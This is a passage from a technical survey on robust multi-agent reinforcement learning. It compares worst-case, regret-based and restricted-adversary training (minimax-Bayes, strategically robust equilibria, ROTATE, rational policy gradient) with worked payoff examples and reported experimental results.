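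The zoo controller did worse than the one from the chain, although it had trained against more adversaries. But the chain's controllers were inconsistent. The sixth could no longer handle random errors, and the ninth could no longer work well with accurate sensors. In nearly every round, the zoo produced the best controller for both of those ordinary conditions. The chain's good result therefore depended on picking the right controller. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking is weak evidence for choosing a chain over a zoo.

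### Where the results agree and conflict

In the robotics, sports and Go experiments, an agent could do well against its training adversaries and still lose badly to new ones. Results are mixed on whether training against more adversaries solves this problem. Populations clearly helped in Hopper and laser tag, but a chain beat a zoo in the wind-farm study, and self-play matched or beat population methods in the five games where exploitability was computed exactly.

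Part of the disagreement comes from counting adversaries without considering how different or how well trained they are. The nine Go adversaries shared one basic strategy, and eleven Hopper adversaries had to split the training experience that a single adversary would get. The policy-gradient results also suggest that some weaknesses come from the learning rule, so a better rule may help more than extra opponents in those cases.

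The studies also use different tests, and a robot that copes with swapped adversaries or altered friction may still fail against an attacker trained against it. An attacker that works well against one agent may also miss another's weaknesses, as in the poker experiments of Timbers and colleagues. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found this problem with attackers that alter the observations of simulated robots. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another, so a small set of attackers could make an agent look more robust than it was. Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200.

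## Whether minimax policies become too conservative

Critics of minimax training argue that it generally produces conservative policies, which give up reward against ordinary co-players in order to lose less against the worst ones. For example, Littman's minimax-Q players won about half their games against a hand-built opponent, while the more exploitable Q-learning player won three quarters. The criticism means something different in each type of game.

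### Zero-sum games

A security strategy in a zero-sum game is safe, but it may earn nothing extra from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability earns 0 on average even against an opponent that always plays rock, although paper would win every throw.

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent that has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If those frequencies continue, always playing scissors earns an average of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 points per throw. The paper notes that modelling and exploiting weak opponents has also won much more than equilibrium play in two-player Texas hold'em poker. But the opponent may change its strategy, and a player who always chooses scissors loses every throw to rock. Safe exploitation is a compromise that tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing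 the value of the game on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends it to players that know only an approximate equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors makes security strategies look worse than they often are, because no reply to the equal mix is a mistake. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) includes a zero-sum game in which some replies are mistakes. These are the row player's payoffs:

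| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Playing each row one third of the time guarantees 0, which is the value of the game. It earns 0 against Replies 1 and 2, but 1/3 against Reply 3 and 2/3 against Reply 4, without any model of the opponent. Playing only Rows 1 and 2, half the time each, also guarantees 0, and it earns 1 against Replies 3 and 4. The two mixtures are equally good under the maximin criterion, which depends only on the payoff against the worst reply. A minimax learner can therefore settle on a needlessly conservative policy when a better one has the same guarantee.

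### General-sum games

In a general-sum game, the worst case may require a co-player to act against its own interests. Suppose one driver has a green light and another has a red one. For the driver with the green light, going earns 5 points if the other stops and −100 if the other runs the light, while waiting earns 0 either way. The security strategy is to wait at every green light, even though the other driver would also be hurt in a crash. On average, going is better as long as fewer than one driver in 21 runs the light.

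M3DDPG, the minimax method of Li and colleagues, trains each agent as if all other agents, even teammates, act against it. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, call this assumption too "pessimistic" for games that are not purely competitive. In three games, they compared M3DDPG with MADDPG and with their own method, which trains separate policies for different conditions and chooses among them during play. M3DDPG came last in cooperative navigation, the only fully cooperative game, and did better in predator-prey, the most competitive one.

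This pattern is consistent with minimax policies being too conservative, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Wang and Wu varied the wind in cooperative navigation and trained M3DDPG against both the worst-case wind and the worst-case actions by teammates. Training against either could have made the policy too cautious and lowered its score.

### Cooperative games

An unrestricted adversary in a cooperative game can refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) illustrates this with a matrix game in which one of the adversary's actions gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the maximin objective ranks all policies equally.

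The same thing happened in a game where two agents earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. The adversary learned to collect no coins, and the agent trained against it ended with a reward of 0.0, compared with 0.98 for self-play. This is worse than being too conservative, because the agent lost reward with ordinary partners without gaining any protection.

Training to minimize regret avoids part of the problem, because a partner with which every policy fails adds no regret. The same issue arises with a single agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that an agent trained to maximize its worst-case return can learn the wrong goal if even the best policy earns little in some environments. Other remedies require adversaries to behave rationally or restrict them to a bounded set.

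### How common the worst opponent has to be

Even when the worst case is informative, whether a cautious policy is worthwhile depends on how often the agent meets the worst co-player. The earlier example had three policies, Safe, Balanced and Greedy, which earned (3, 3, 3), (2, 6, 8) and (0, 7, 10) against three opponents. Suppose the agent meets Opponent 1 with probability $w$, and the other two with probability $(1-w)/2$ each. The average rewards are then

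$$\text{Safe} = 3, \qquad \text{Balanced} = 7 - 5w, \qquad \text{Greedy} = 8.5 - 8.5w.$$

Greedy is best when $w$ is below 3/7, Balanced is best from there up to 4/5, and Safe is best above 4/5:

| Probability of Opponent 1 | Safe | Balanced | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| 3/7 | 3.00 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| 4/5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| 9/10 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.85 |

If the opponents are equally likely, Safe earns just over half as much reward as Greedy on average. Safe has the highest average reward only if Opponent 1 makes up more than 80% of encounters. A designer who knows that Opponent 1 is rare should not train for the worst case, unless a single very low score would be unacceptable.

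### A worst-case prior over known partners

Often the designer has examples of possible co-players but does not know how common each one is. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) addresses this problem for agents that have to work with unfamiliar partners. Its method keeps the population of training partners fixed, as in ensemble training, but trains the agent for the worst prior over that population. Training changes only how often the agent meets each partner, so no partner learns to harm it.

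The idea comes from statistics, where it is called minimax-Bayes. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) had already applied it to a single agent that does not know which environment it will face. In the paper's tests, policies trained for the worst prior were more robust than policies trained for a uniform one.

Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the population of partners. Villin and colleagues call each possible team a scenario, $\sigma$. In a two-player game, the scenarios pair the agent with each member of $\mathcal{B}$ or with a copy of itself, so ten partners give eleven scenarios. If $\beta(\sigma)$ is the probability of a scenario and $U(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average return of the agent and any copies of it, the objective is

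$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \; \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma).$$

For any fixed policy, the worst prior puts all its probability on the scenario where the policy does worst. The objective therefore has the same solution as maximising the lowest return in the population. Mixed priors help during training because they let the agent practise with several difficult partners at once.

#### Why the order of choice does not matter

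Villin and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary player, "nature", picks the prior. They argue that the game has a value, meaning that the result is the same whichever player chooses first:

$$\max_\pi \min_\beta U(\pi, \beta) = \min_\beta \max_\pi U(\pi, \beta).$$

The argument has three steps. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies. A policy that randomises has the same effect as drawing one of these deterministic policies, $d$, with some probability $\phi(d)$. The expected return is then

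$$U(\pi, \beta) = \sum_d \sum_\sigma \phi(d)\, \beta(\sigma)\, U(d, \sigma),$$

which is the formula for an ordinary matrix game with mixed strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that such a game has a value.

The argument works when every partner is fixed, but it doesn't cover the scenario where the policy plays with a copy of itself. In the matching game, where partners earn 10 points for choosing the same letter, always choosing A earns 10 with a copy, and so does always choosing B. A policy that flips a coin between A and B earns only 5 on average, although the formula gives 10. The return is no longer linear in $\phi$ because the policy also determines what its partner does.

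In the Safe, Balanced and Greedy table, if Opponent 1 has probability 4/5 and the others have 1/10 each, no policy averages more than 3, so this is a worst-case prior. Safe and Balanced both average exactly 3 under it, but Balanced earns only 2 against Opponent 1. A designer who found this prior and then trained a best response to it might therefore get Balanced, which does not guarantee 3. To avoid this, the designer has to solve for the policy and the prior together.

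#### Gradient descent-ascent

Villin and colleagues look for the solution with gradient descent-ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the prior to lower the agent's return and the policy to raise it:

1. Start with a random policy and a uniform prior.
2. Measure the policy's return in every scenario.
3. Lower each scenario's probability in proportion to its return, then adjust the results to the nearest set of non-negative probabilities that add up to 1.
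4. Improve the policy by one gradient step, weighting the scenarios by the prior.
5. Repeat, and finally pick one of the policies from the run at random.

Suppose the current policy is Balanced, each opponent has probability 1/3, and the prior's learning rate is 0.05. The returns are 2, 6 and 8, so Step 3 subtracts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 from the three probabilities. The results add up to 0.2, so the adjustment adds the missing 0.8 in equal parts and gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The agent will now train most often against Opponent 1.

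A second version of the algorithm trains for minimax regret and raises the probability of scenarios with high regret. Balanced has regrets of 1, 1 and 2 against the three opponents, so the probabilities become about 0.317, 0.317 and 0.367. Balanced then trains most against Opponent 3, because Greedy would earn 2 points more there, even though Balanced already earns its highest reward against that opponent. This version takes more computation because it has to measure regret.

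Villin and colleagues say the version that needs less computation is adequate if, in every scenario, at least two policies earn different returns. This condition rules out a partner with which every policy earns the same return, but not one with which the best policy earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. The prior could still put nearly all its weight on such a partner.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the regret version converges for simple policies that store separate probabilities for every possible history. Even then, it is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes bring no improvement, which may not be the true optimum. No such proof covers neural networks or agents that play with copies of themselves. Villin and colleagues use slightly older versions of the policy as the copies, and these change more slowly than the current policy.

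### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player, three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game small enough for exact calculation. In each round, each player earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move. Others did the opposite of the agent's last move, kept defecting after the agent defected once, or acted at random. Villin and colleagues compared maximin utility, which maximises the lowest return, with minimax regret and with ordinary ensemble training on a uniform prior. They then tested the policies with 512 new partners, each with action probabilities within 0.25 of a training partner's.

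| Training | Average, training partners | Worst case | Largest regret | Average, new partners | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

With the training partners, each method did best on its own training objective. Maximin training raised the worst case from 2.00 to 3.00 and lowered the average from 8.54 to 7.69, a loss of 10%. By that measure, its policy is conservative in the way the criticism claims. If some encounters are with the partner that the uniform policy does worst with, and the rest follow the uniform prior, the maximin policy is certain to do better on average only when that partner makes up more than about 46% of encounters.

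#### The habit of defecting

The maximin policy defected almost all the time. Villin and colleagues explain that the prior settled on the partner that always defects, so the agent got no practice with cooperative partners and did not learn how to respond to them. They suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case performance with less regret and better average performance.

The payoffs here allow little such improvement. To earn 3 points with a partner that always defects, a policy has to defect in every round for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy therefore always defect and earn 3 points each, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. This explains the regret of 9.00, which no policy with the full guarantee can reduce.

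The average is slightly less constrained, because once a partner has cooperated in the first round, the agent has 5 points and can no longer fall below 3. It could then cooperate in the second round and defect in the last, which would earn 10 points instead of 7 with tit-for-tat. But the same sequence would earn 10 instead of 15 with the partner that does the opposite of the agent's last move, and 1 point less with both the unconditional cooperator and the grudge-holder. Defecting in every round averages about 7.6 across the listed scenarios, close to the reported 7.69. The lower average is therefore mostly due to the guarantee, although lack of practice could reduce the average more in a population with many tit-for-tat players.

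#### New partners and a different population

With the new partners, maximin training had the best worst case and also the highest average, 8.34 compared with 8.07 for the uniform prior. Villin and colleagues conclude that training for the average of a population does not ensure the best results with new partners.

The prisoner's dilemma itself may explain much of this reversal. Against any fixed action by the partner, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. Cooperating earns more only if the partner responds to it, and random changes to the partner's policy tend to make its responses less reliable. Such changes favor agents that usually defect, but they may not favor cautious agents in other games.

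How much the maximin policy lowers the average score also depends heavily on the partner population. A 2024 workshop version of the study, *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used only four partners: the cooperator, the defector, tit-for-tat and the grudge-holder. The maximin policy averaged 6.82 and the uniform policy 10.0, a loss of 32% instead of 10%. Three of these four partners reward or at least permit cooperation, so preparing for the fourth lowered the average more. With 32 randomly generated test partners, the maximin policy again scored higher, 8.65 against 7.74.

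### Results in cooperative cooking

The results in a cooking game were very different. Villin and colleagues used two kitchens from Melting Pot, the suite of tests with hidden co-players. Each soup is worth 20 points, as in Overcooked, but each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The agents were recurrent neural networks, which can remember what a partner has done. Each method trained them for 40 million steps.

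Villin and colleagues gave the ten training partners different attitudes to risk and to one another's rewards. Some put weight on the team's total and others mainly on their own deliveries. The tests used a second, hidden population of ten, made in the same way with another random seed, and Melting Pot's own scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues describe the three scenarios for one of the kitchens, which pair the agent with a skilled chef, a less skilled one, or a partner that never moves, leaving the agent to do all the work.

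| Training | Average, training partners | Worst case | Average, hidden partners | Worst case | Average, Melting Pot | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Uniform prior | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Fictitious self-play | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
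| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Training for difficult partners evidently did not make the maximin policy too conservative with good ones. It had the highest average and the best worst case with all three groups of partners. In the Melting Pot scenarios, its average was equivalent to almost 14 soups per game, compared with fewer than 9 for the policy trained with a uniform prior. Its worst result in those scenarios was better than the uniform policy's average.

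Minimax regret training came second on most measures. It had the lowest maximum regret with both training and hidden partners, but maximin training had the lowest in the Melting Pot scenarios, at 118.0 against 187.1 for minimax regret training. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best possible returns were too rough to guide regret training well.

#### Better objective or faster learning

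In the first column of the cooking table, maximin training beat uniform training by 57 points on average return with the training partners. Uniform training aims to maximise this average, so if it had succeeded, no other policy could have scored higher. The uniform policy must therefore have been far from the best policy for its own objective, and the comparison reflects how quickly the methods learned more than how much return is lost by training for each objective.

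The learning curves support this explanation. In one kitchen, uniform training made no progress with at least one partner, and its worst-case return stayed close to zero. Maximin training gives the agent more practice with such a partner, and what it learns may help with the others. Villin and colleagues compare the effect to a curriculum, in which the choice of exercises changes as the learner improves. With much more training, the uniform policy would presumably catch up in average return, and maximin training might then lower the average return, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. For a designer with a limited training budget, though, maximin training is still the better choice because it learns faster.

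Chance alone probably does not explain the difference. The Melting Pot averages differ by 102 points, with standard errors of 4.9 for maximin training and 21.1 for the uniform prior. However, those standard errors come from only three seeds, and every run used the same training population and the same hidden test population. They measure how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they would change with different partners.

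#### Partners who want soup

The cooking population contained no saboteurs. Each partner earned points for its own deliveries and for adding tomatoes to the pot. The most competitive partners lost 0.2 points for every point a teammate earned, so they had a slight incentive to hinder teammates but a much stronger one to cook. Villin and colleagues chose these reward ranges by trial to get varied, cooperative partners.

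In such a population, the worst partner probably contributes little or gets in the way. An agent that prepares for it learns to do every job in the kitchen and move around obstacles, which are useful skills with any partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting protects the agent from a defector but provokes retaliation from tit-for-tat.

A partner that stood in front of the plates all game would probably have changed the result. Every policy would score close to zero with that partner, so the maximin prior would shift towards it until the agent hardly practised with anyone else. The method limits this slightly by picking a training scenario at random 5% of the time. With a uniform prior, that partner would be one of twelve scenarios and would waste only about 8% of the training.

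### How far the guarantee reaches

In the cooking game, the maximin policy's worst-case score fell 71%, from 225.3 with the training partners, which its guarantee covers, to 66.0 with the hidden partners. The hidden partners came from the same training procedure, so they were more like the training partners than many that an agent might meet in practice.

Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for new partners that resemble the training partners. To measure the distance between two partners, they add up the differences in their action probabilities in each state and take the largest total. If every new partner is within $\varepsilon$ of some training partner, the worst case can fall by at most

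$$\frac{\varepsilon\, T^2\, r_{\max}}{2},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The number of steps enters as a square because a different action changes the immediate reward and can also change everything that follows.

In the prisoner's dilemma tests, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $T = 3$ and $r_{\max} = 5$, so the theorem allows an error of $0.5 \times 9 \times 5 / 2 = 11.25$ points in a game where the highest possible score is 15. The maximin policy's worst case is 3.00, so the theorem guarantees only a score of at least −8.25, which is uninformative because no player can score below 0. To limit the error to 1 point, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.044, which means that a partner's probability of cooperating could change by only about 2 percentage points. In a game with hundreds of steps, the new partners would have to be almost identical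 to the old ones.

The policy's worst case still stayed at 3.00 with the new partners. One reason is that its worst partner is a copy of itself, which does not change when the other partners do. The more fundamental reason is that defecting earns at least 1 point per round whatever the partner does, so defecting three times guarantees at least 3 points. This guarantee comes from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and the cooking game has no comparable safe action.

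### When the charge holds

A minimax policy is too conservative when protecting against the worst co-player lowers its reward with the others and the worst co-player is rare. Both conditions are necessary. The first did not hold in the cooking game, where learning to cope with an unhelpful partner made the agent better with every partner. It did hold in the prisoner's dilemma, where the maximin policy's guarantee lowered its average return by a tenth in one population and by about a third in another.

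The criticism that minimax policies are too conservative is strongest when the training adversary can do things that no real co-player has reason to do. The agent may then give up reward for protection it will never need, or learn nothing if the adversary can make every policy fail. The criticism is weakest in competitive games against opponents that will study the agent and adapt to it, because the worst opponent may be rare at first but becomes common once someone finds a weakness they can exploit.

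## Ways to make worst-case training less pessimistic

Researchers have tried to make worst-case training less cautious by restricting the adversary. Some methods keep its behaviour close to what the agent expects. Others reward it for exposing the agent's mistakes rather than causing harm, or allow only behaviour that would make sense with at least one partner.

### Opponents that mostly follow a model

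Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), for poker programs that have a model of their opponent. The best response to the model earns the most if the model is right, but it can lose heavily if the model is wrong. They therefore assume that the opponent follows the model $\sigma_m$ with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most:

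$$\max_\pi \Big[\, p\, J(\pi, \sigma_m) + (1-p) \min_\sigma J(\pi, \sigma) \Big].$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives a security strategy, and $p = 1$ gives the best response to the model.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent from the previous section, which played rock 25% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 15%, can serve as the model. The solution changes at two values of $p$:

| $p$ | Agent's policy | Average if the model is right | Worst case |
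|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 5/9 to 8/9 | Paper 1/3, scissors 2/3 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always scissors | 0.35 | −1 |

The middle policy earns 76% of the available profit and risks only a third as much as always playing scissors. Johanson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two-player Texas hold'em. Their counter-strategies were much harder to exploit than best responses but still profited from an opponent's suspected habits.

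The method needs a model, and the agent deliberately becomes exploitable to profit from that model. In the example, an opponent could play mostly paper until the agent settles on the middle policy, then switch to rock and win a third of a point per throw.

### A limited distance from expected play

A designer without a model can start from how the other players would behave at equilibrium. In a strategically robust equilibrium, which Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) define in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a distance $\varepsilon$ of what the others actually do:

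$$\bar\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} \; \min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})} U_i(\pi_i, \sigma).$$

The set $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})$ contains every strategy that the adversary can reach from $\bar\pi_{-i}$ by shifting probability between actions, where each shift is weighted by the distance between the two actions and the weighted total is at most $\varepsilon$. The designer sets these distances, so braking, for instance, can be closer to slowing down than to accelerating. If all actions are equally far apart, the weighted total is the total variation distance from the section on robust Markov games. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a very large $\varepsilon$ gives security strategies. M3DDPG's perturbation size $\alpha$ plays a similar role, but it limits changes to single actions rather than to whole strategies.

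In one example, a self-driving car approaches a family that wants to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. At one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but in a collision the car would lose 50 points and the family 100. If both play their security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. For every radius between 0.11 and 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits. Slowing down gives the car a better average score than maintaining speed if at least about 3% of families cross unexpectedly.

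#### When caution helps everyone

Caution can also raise the payoffs of all players, even when nobody deviates. Lanzetti and colleagues show this with a worker who may shirk and an employer who may inspect. The worker's payoff comes first:

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, for average payoffs of 5 and −2.5, respectively. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the worker allows for inspections 25 percentage points more frequent than expected. Shirking stops being worthwhile once this higher rate exceeds one half, so the actual inspection rate settles at one quarter. The employer makes the same allowance for shirking, which also falls to one quarter. The payoffs rise to 5.625 and 0.625.

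Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and also find it among drivers choosing routes and among competing firms. Each firm produces less because it fears that its rivals will flood the market, and all the firms earn more. In the simplest case, with two firms, this fear has the same effect as higher production costs. Lower output also raises prices, so some of the firms' gain comes from their customers.

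#### Rivals and conventions

In a two-player zero-sum game, the radius makes no difference. Each player can guarantee the value of the game, so at a strategically robust equilibrium each expects exactly that value, and no permitted deviation by the opponent lowers it. Because a player's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, larger deviations cannot lower it either, so the player has a security strategy. Unlike restricted Nash response, strategically robust equilibrium therefore does not let a player exploit a weak opponent.

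A small radius also fails to resolve clashing conventions. In the game where partners earn 10 points for choosing the same letter, "both choose A" and "both choose B" remain equilibria for every radius below one half. A stranger who follows the other convention is at distance 1, outside the set. Above one half, the players flip coins and earn 5 on average.

#### Penalties instead of a fixed radius

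Computing a strategically robust equilibrium is no harder in principle than computing a Nash equilibrium, but the method for finite games needs a full table of payoffs. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* adapts a related idea to deep reinforcement learning. The imagined adversary may choose any strategy $\sigma$ but pays for departing from the partners' real one:

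$$\min_\sigma \Big[\, U_i(\pi_i, \sigma) + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(\sigma, \pi_{-i}) \Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a larger $\tau$ lowers the penalty for a given difference. The divergence is infinite if $\sigma$ uses an action that the partners never take, so this adversary cannot prepare the agent for new actions. The training method reduces this problem by rewarding randomness, which keeps every action possible.

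Too much caution can still do harm. Suppose two robots push an object and need a combined force of 1, and each pays for its own effort. At equilibrium each pushes with an average force of $1/(3 - \tau\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the weight on randomness. Leaving out the cost of random variation, which does not depend on $\tau$, the results are:

| $\tau\epsilon$ | Force per robot | Payoff per robot |
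|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.125 |

Without risk aversion, each robot leaves too much of the work to the other. Moderate risk aversion corrects this, but at $\tau\epsilon = 1$ the robots put in so much effort that they do worse than they do without risk aversion.

In *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026) use a penalty in problems where players steer a shared system over time. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' controls, and costs are quadratic. The adversary replaces the other players' controls $u_{-i}$ with its own, $d$, and incurs a penalty of $m\lVert d - u_{-i} \rVert^2$. A larger $m$ keeps $d$ closer to $u_{-i}$.

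In one game, both players want to bring the state to zero, but it grows by 5% per step if neither acts. Under the Nash policies, it shrinks by only about 2% per step for most of the game, so a small mistake by either player can make it grow again. If one player prepares for deviations with $m = 1.2$, the state shrinks by about 54% per step.

In a shorter game of the same kind, Velasevic and colleagues added a random constant to player 2's control and ran 100,000 simulations. These are player 1's costs:

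| Percentile of cost | Nash policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 25th | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 50th | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 75th | 3.82 | 3.01 |
| 95th | 10.80 | 8.12 |

The robust policy has a slightly higher cost when things go well and a much lower cost when they go badly. It also did better against a deliberately harmful partner, but the random test is better evidence because that partner copied the adversary the policy had prepared for. The players' total cost fell slightly even without deviations, because each worked harder in case the other did too little. If $m$ is too small, the adversary can drive the cost to infinity and no equilibrium exists.

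### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Rewarding an adversary for regret removes its incentive to create unsolvable situations. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 with PAIRED, a method for generating training environments. An adversary designs environments for two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist. Its reward is regret, estimated as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. An unsolvable maze gives both learners a return of zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building it. Its reward is highest for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

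MAESTRO uses regret to choose both opponents and environments. The adversary can also be a partner $\sigma$ trained to maximise the agent's regret. In the cooking game of the previous section, such a partner gains nothing by blocking the plates all game. Regret training came second in that game.

#### A regret-seeking partner can still be a bad one

Regret ignores how good the best possible result is. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) show this in *ROTATE* with a game in which the agent picks a row, its teammate picks a column, and both receive the payoff:

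| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

With X, the agent earns 5 whatever it does, so its regret is 0. With Y, it could earn 1 by playing A, so if it plays A with probability $q$, its regret is $1 - q$. A regret-seeking teammate therefore picks Y if the agent ever plays B, and the return falls from 5 to below 1. The agent at least learns to play A, which doesn't lower its return with X. In a longer game, though, an agent that trains mostly with such teammates may get little practice at the tasks that competent teammates make possible.

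ROTATE, the paper's training method, also rewards the teammate for being capable of good results. A simple version of its objective is

$$\big[\text{regret}\big] + \lambda \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \sigma).$$

X now scores $5\lambda$ and Y scores $1 - q + \lambda$, so the teammate always prefers X if $\lambda$ is above 1/4. But the agent learns nothing from X, because both rows have the same payoff. The weight $\lambda$ has to be high enough to rule out useless partners but low enough that the agent still has something to learn.

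A partner can get around this simple version by cooperating only when the agent behaves in a particular way. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its ideal partner keeps clear and the pair score highly, so the chef counts as competent. But an agent that comes too close once cannot recover. A partner trained to maximise regret could learn this behaviour because it lowers the agent's score without lowering the ideal partner's.

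ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the states that arise during play as well as from the start. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return that any partner could achieve with the teammate from state $s$. The teammate maximises

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{both}}[\text{regret}(s)] + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{agent}}[V^*(s)] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{ideal}}[V^*(s)],$$

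where "agent" stands for states the teammate reaches with the agent, "ideal" for states it reaches with its best-responding partner, and "both" for an equal mix. A chef that shuts down now loses credit for every state in which it has done so.

#### What ROTATE achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the change in a five-round game where either player can choose a sabotage action that takes a point from both players and ends the game. In more than a third of the possible situations, teammates trained only for regret from the start almost always chose sabotage. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

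ROTATE trains a new teammate in each round and keeps the old ones, so the agent practises with the whole population. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other methods in a foraging game and the five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar test partners for each task. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks.

The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. The best method there trained the agent with teammates that minimised its return. That method was the worst of the six in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where neither player can succeed alone. Training with a hostile partner can teach an agent to be self-sufficient, which is useful only if the agent can do the task alone.

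The best weights also depended on the task. Intermediate values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gave the highest scores with new partners in Counter Circuit, while higher values were better in foraging. ROTATE requires a lot of computation because each round trains a teammate and its best response from scratch. A poorly trained best response makes the estimate of regret wrong.

### Requiring a rational adversary

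Lauffer and colleagues call behaviour that works against an agent's own reward in the underlying game self-sabotage. They rule it out by requiring the adversary's policy $\sigma$ to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

The partner $\pi'$ does not have to be the agent being trained. For example, a cook who walks counterclockwise around the kitchen is rational because some partners do the same, even if the agent always walks clockwise.

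The requirement solves the problem in the matrix game from the previous section, where one of the adversary's actions gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. That action is never a best response, so the adversary may no longer use it. If the agent always plays A, the most harmful action left is the best response to B, and the agent can improve by playing B more often. At the only equilibrium, the agent plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

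#### Manipulators and look-ahead

Checking an adversary against every possible partner would be impractical, so rational policy gradient gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer the adversary towards a policy that hurts the agent. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

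If $\theta$ and $m$ are the parameters of the adversary and its manipulator, the manipulator first works out where the adversary's next learning step would lead:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta U(\theta, m).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The manipulator then changes its own parameters to make that future policy more harmful, with learning rate $\beta$:

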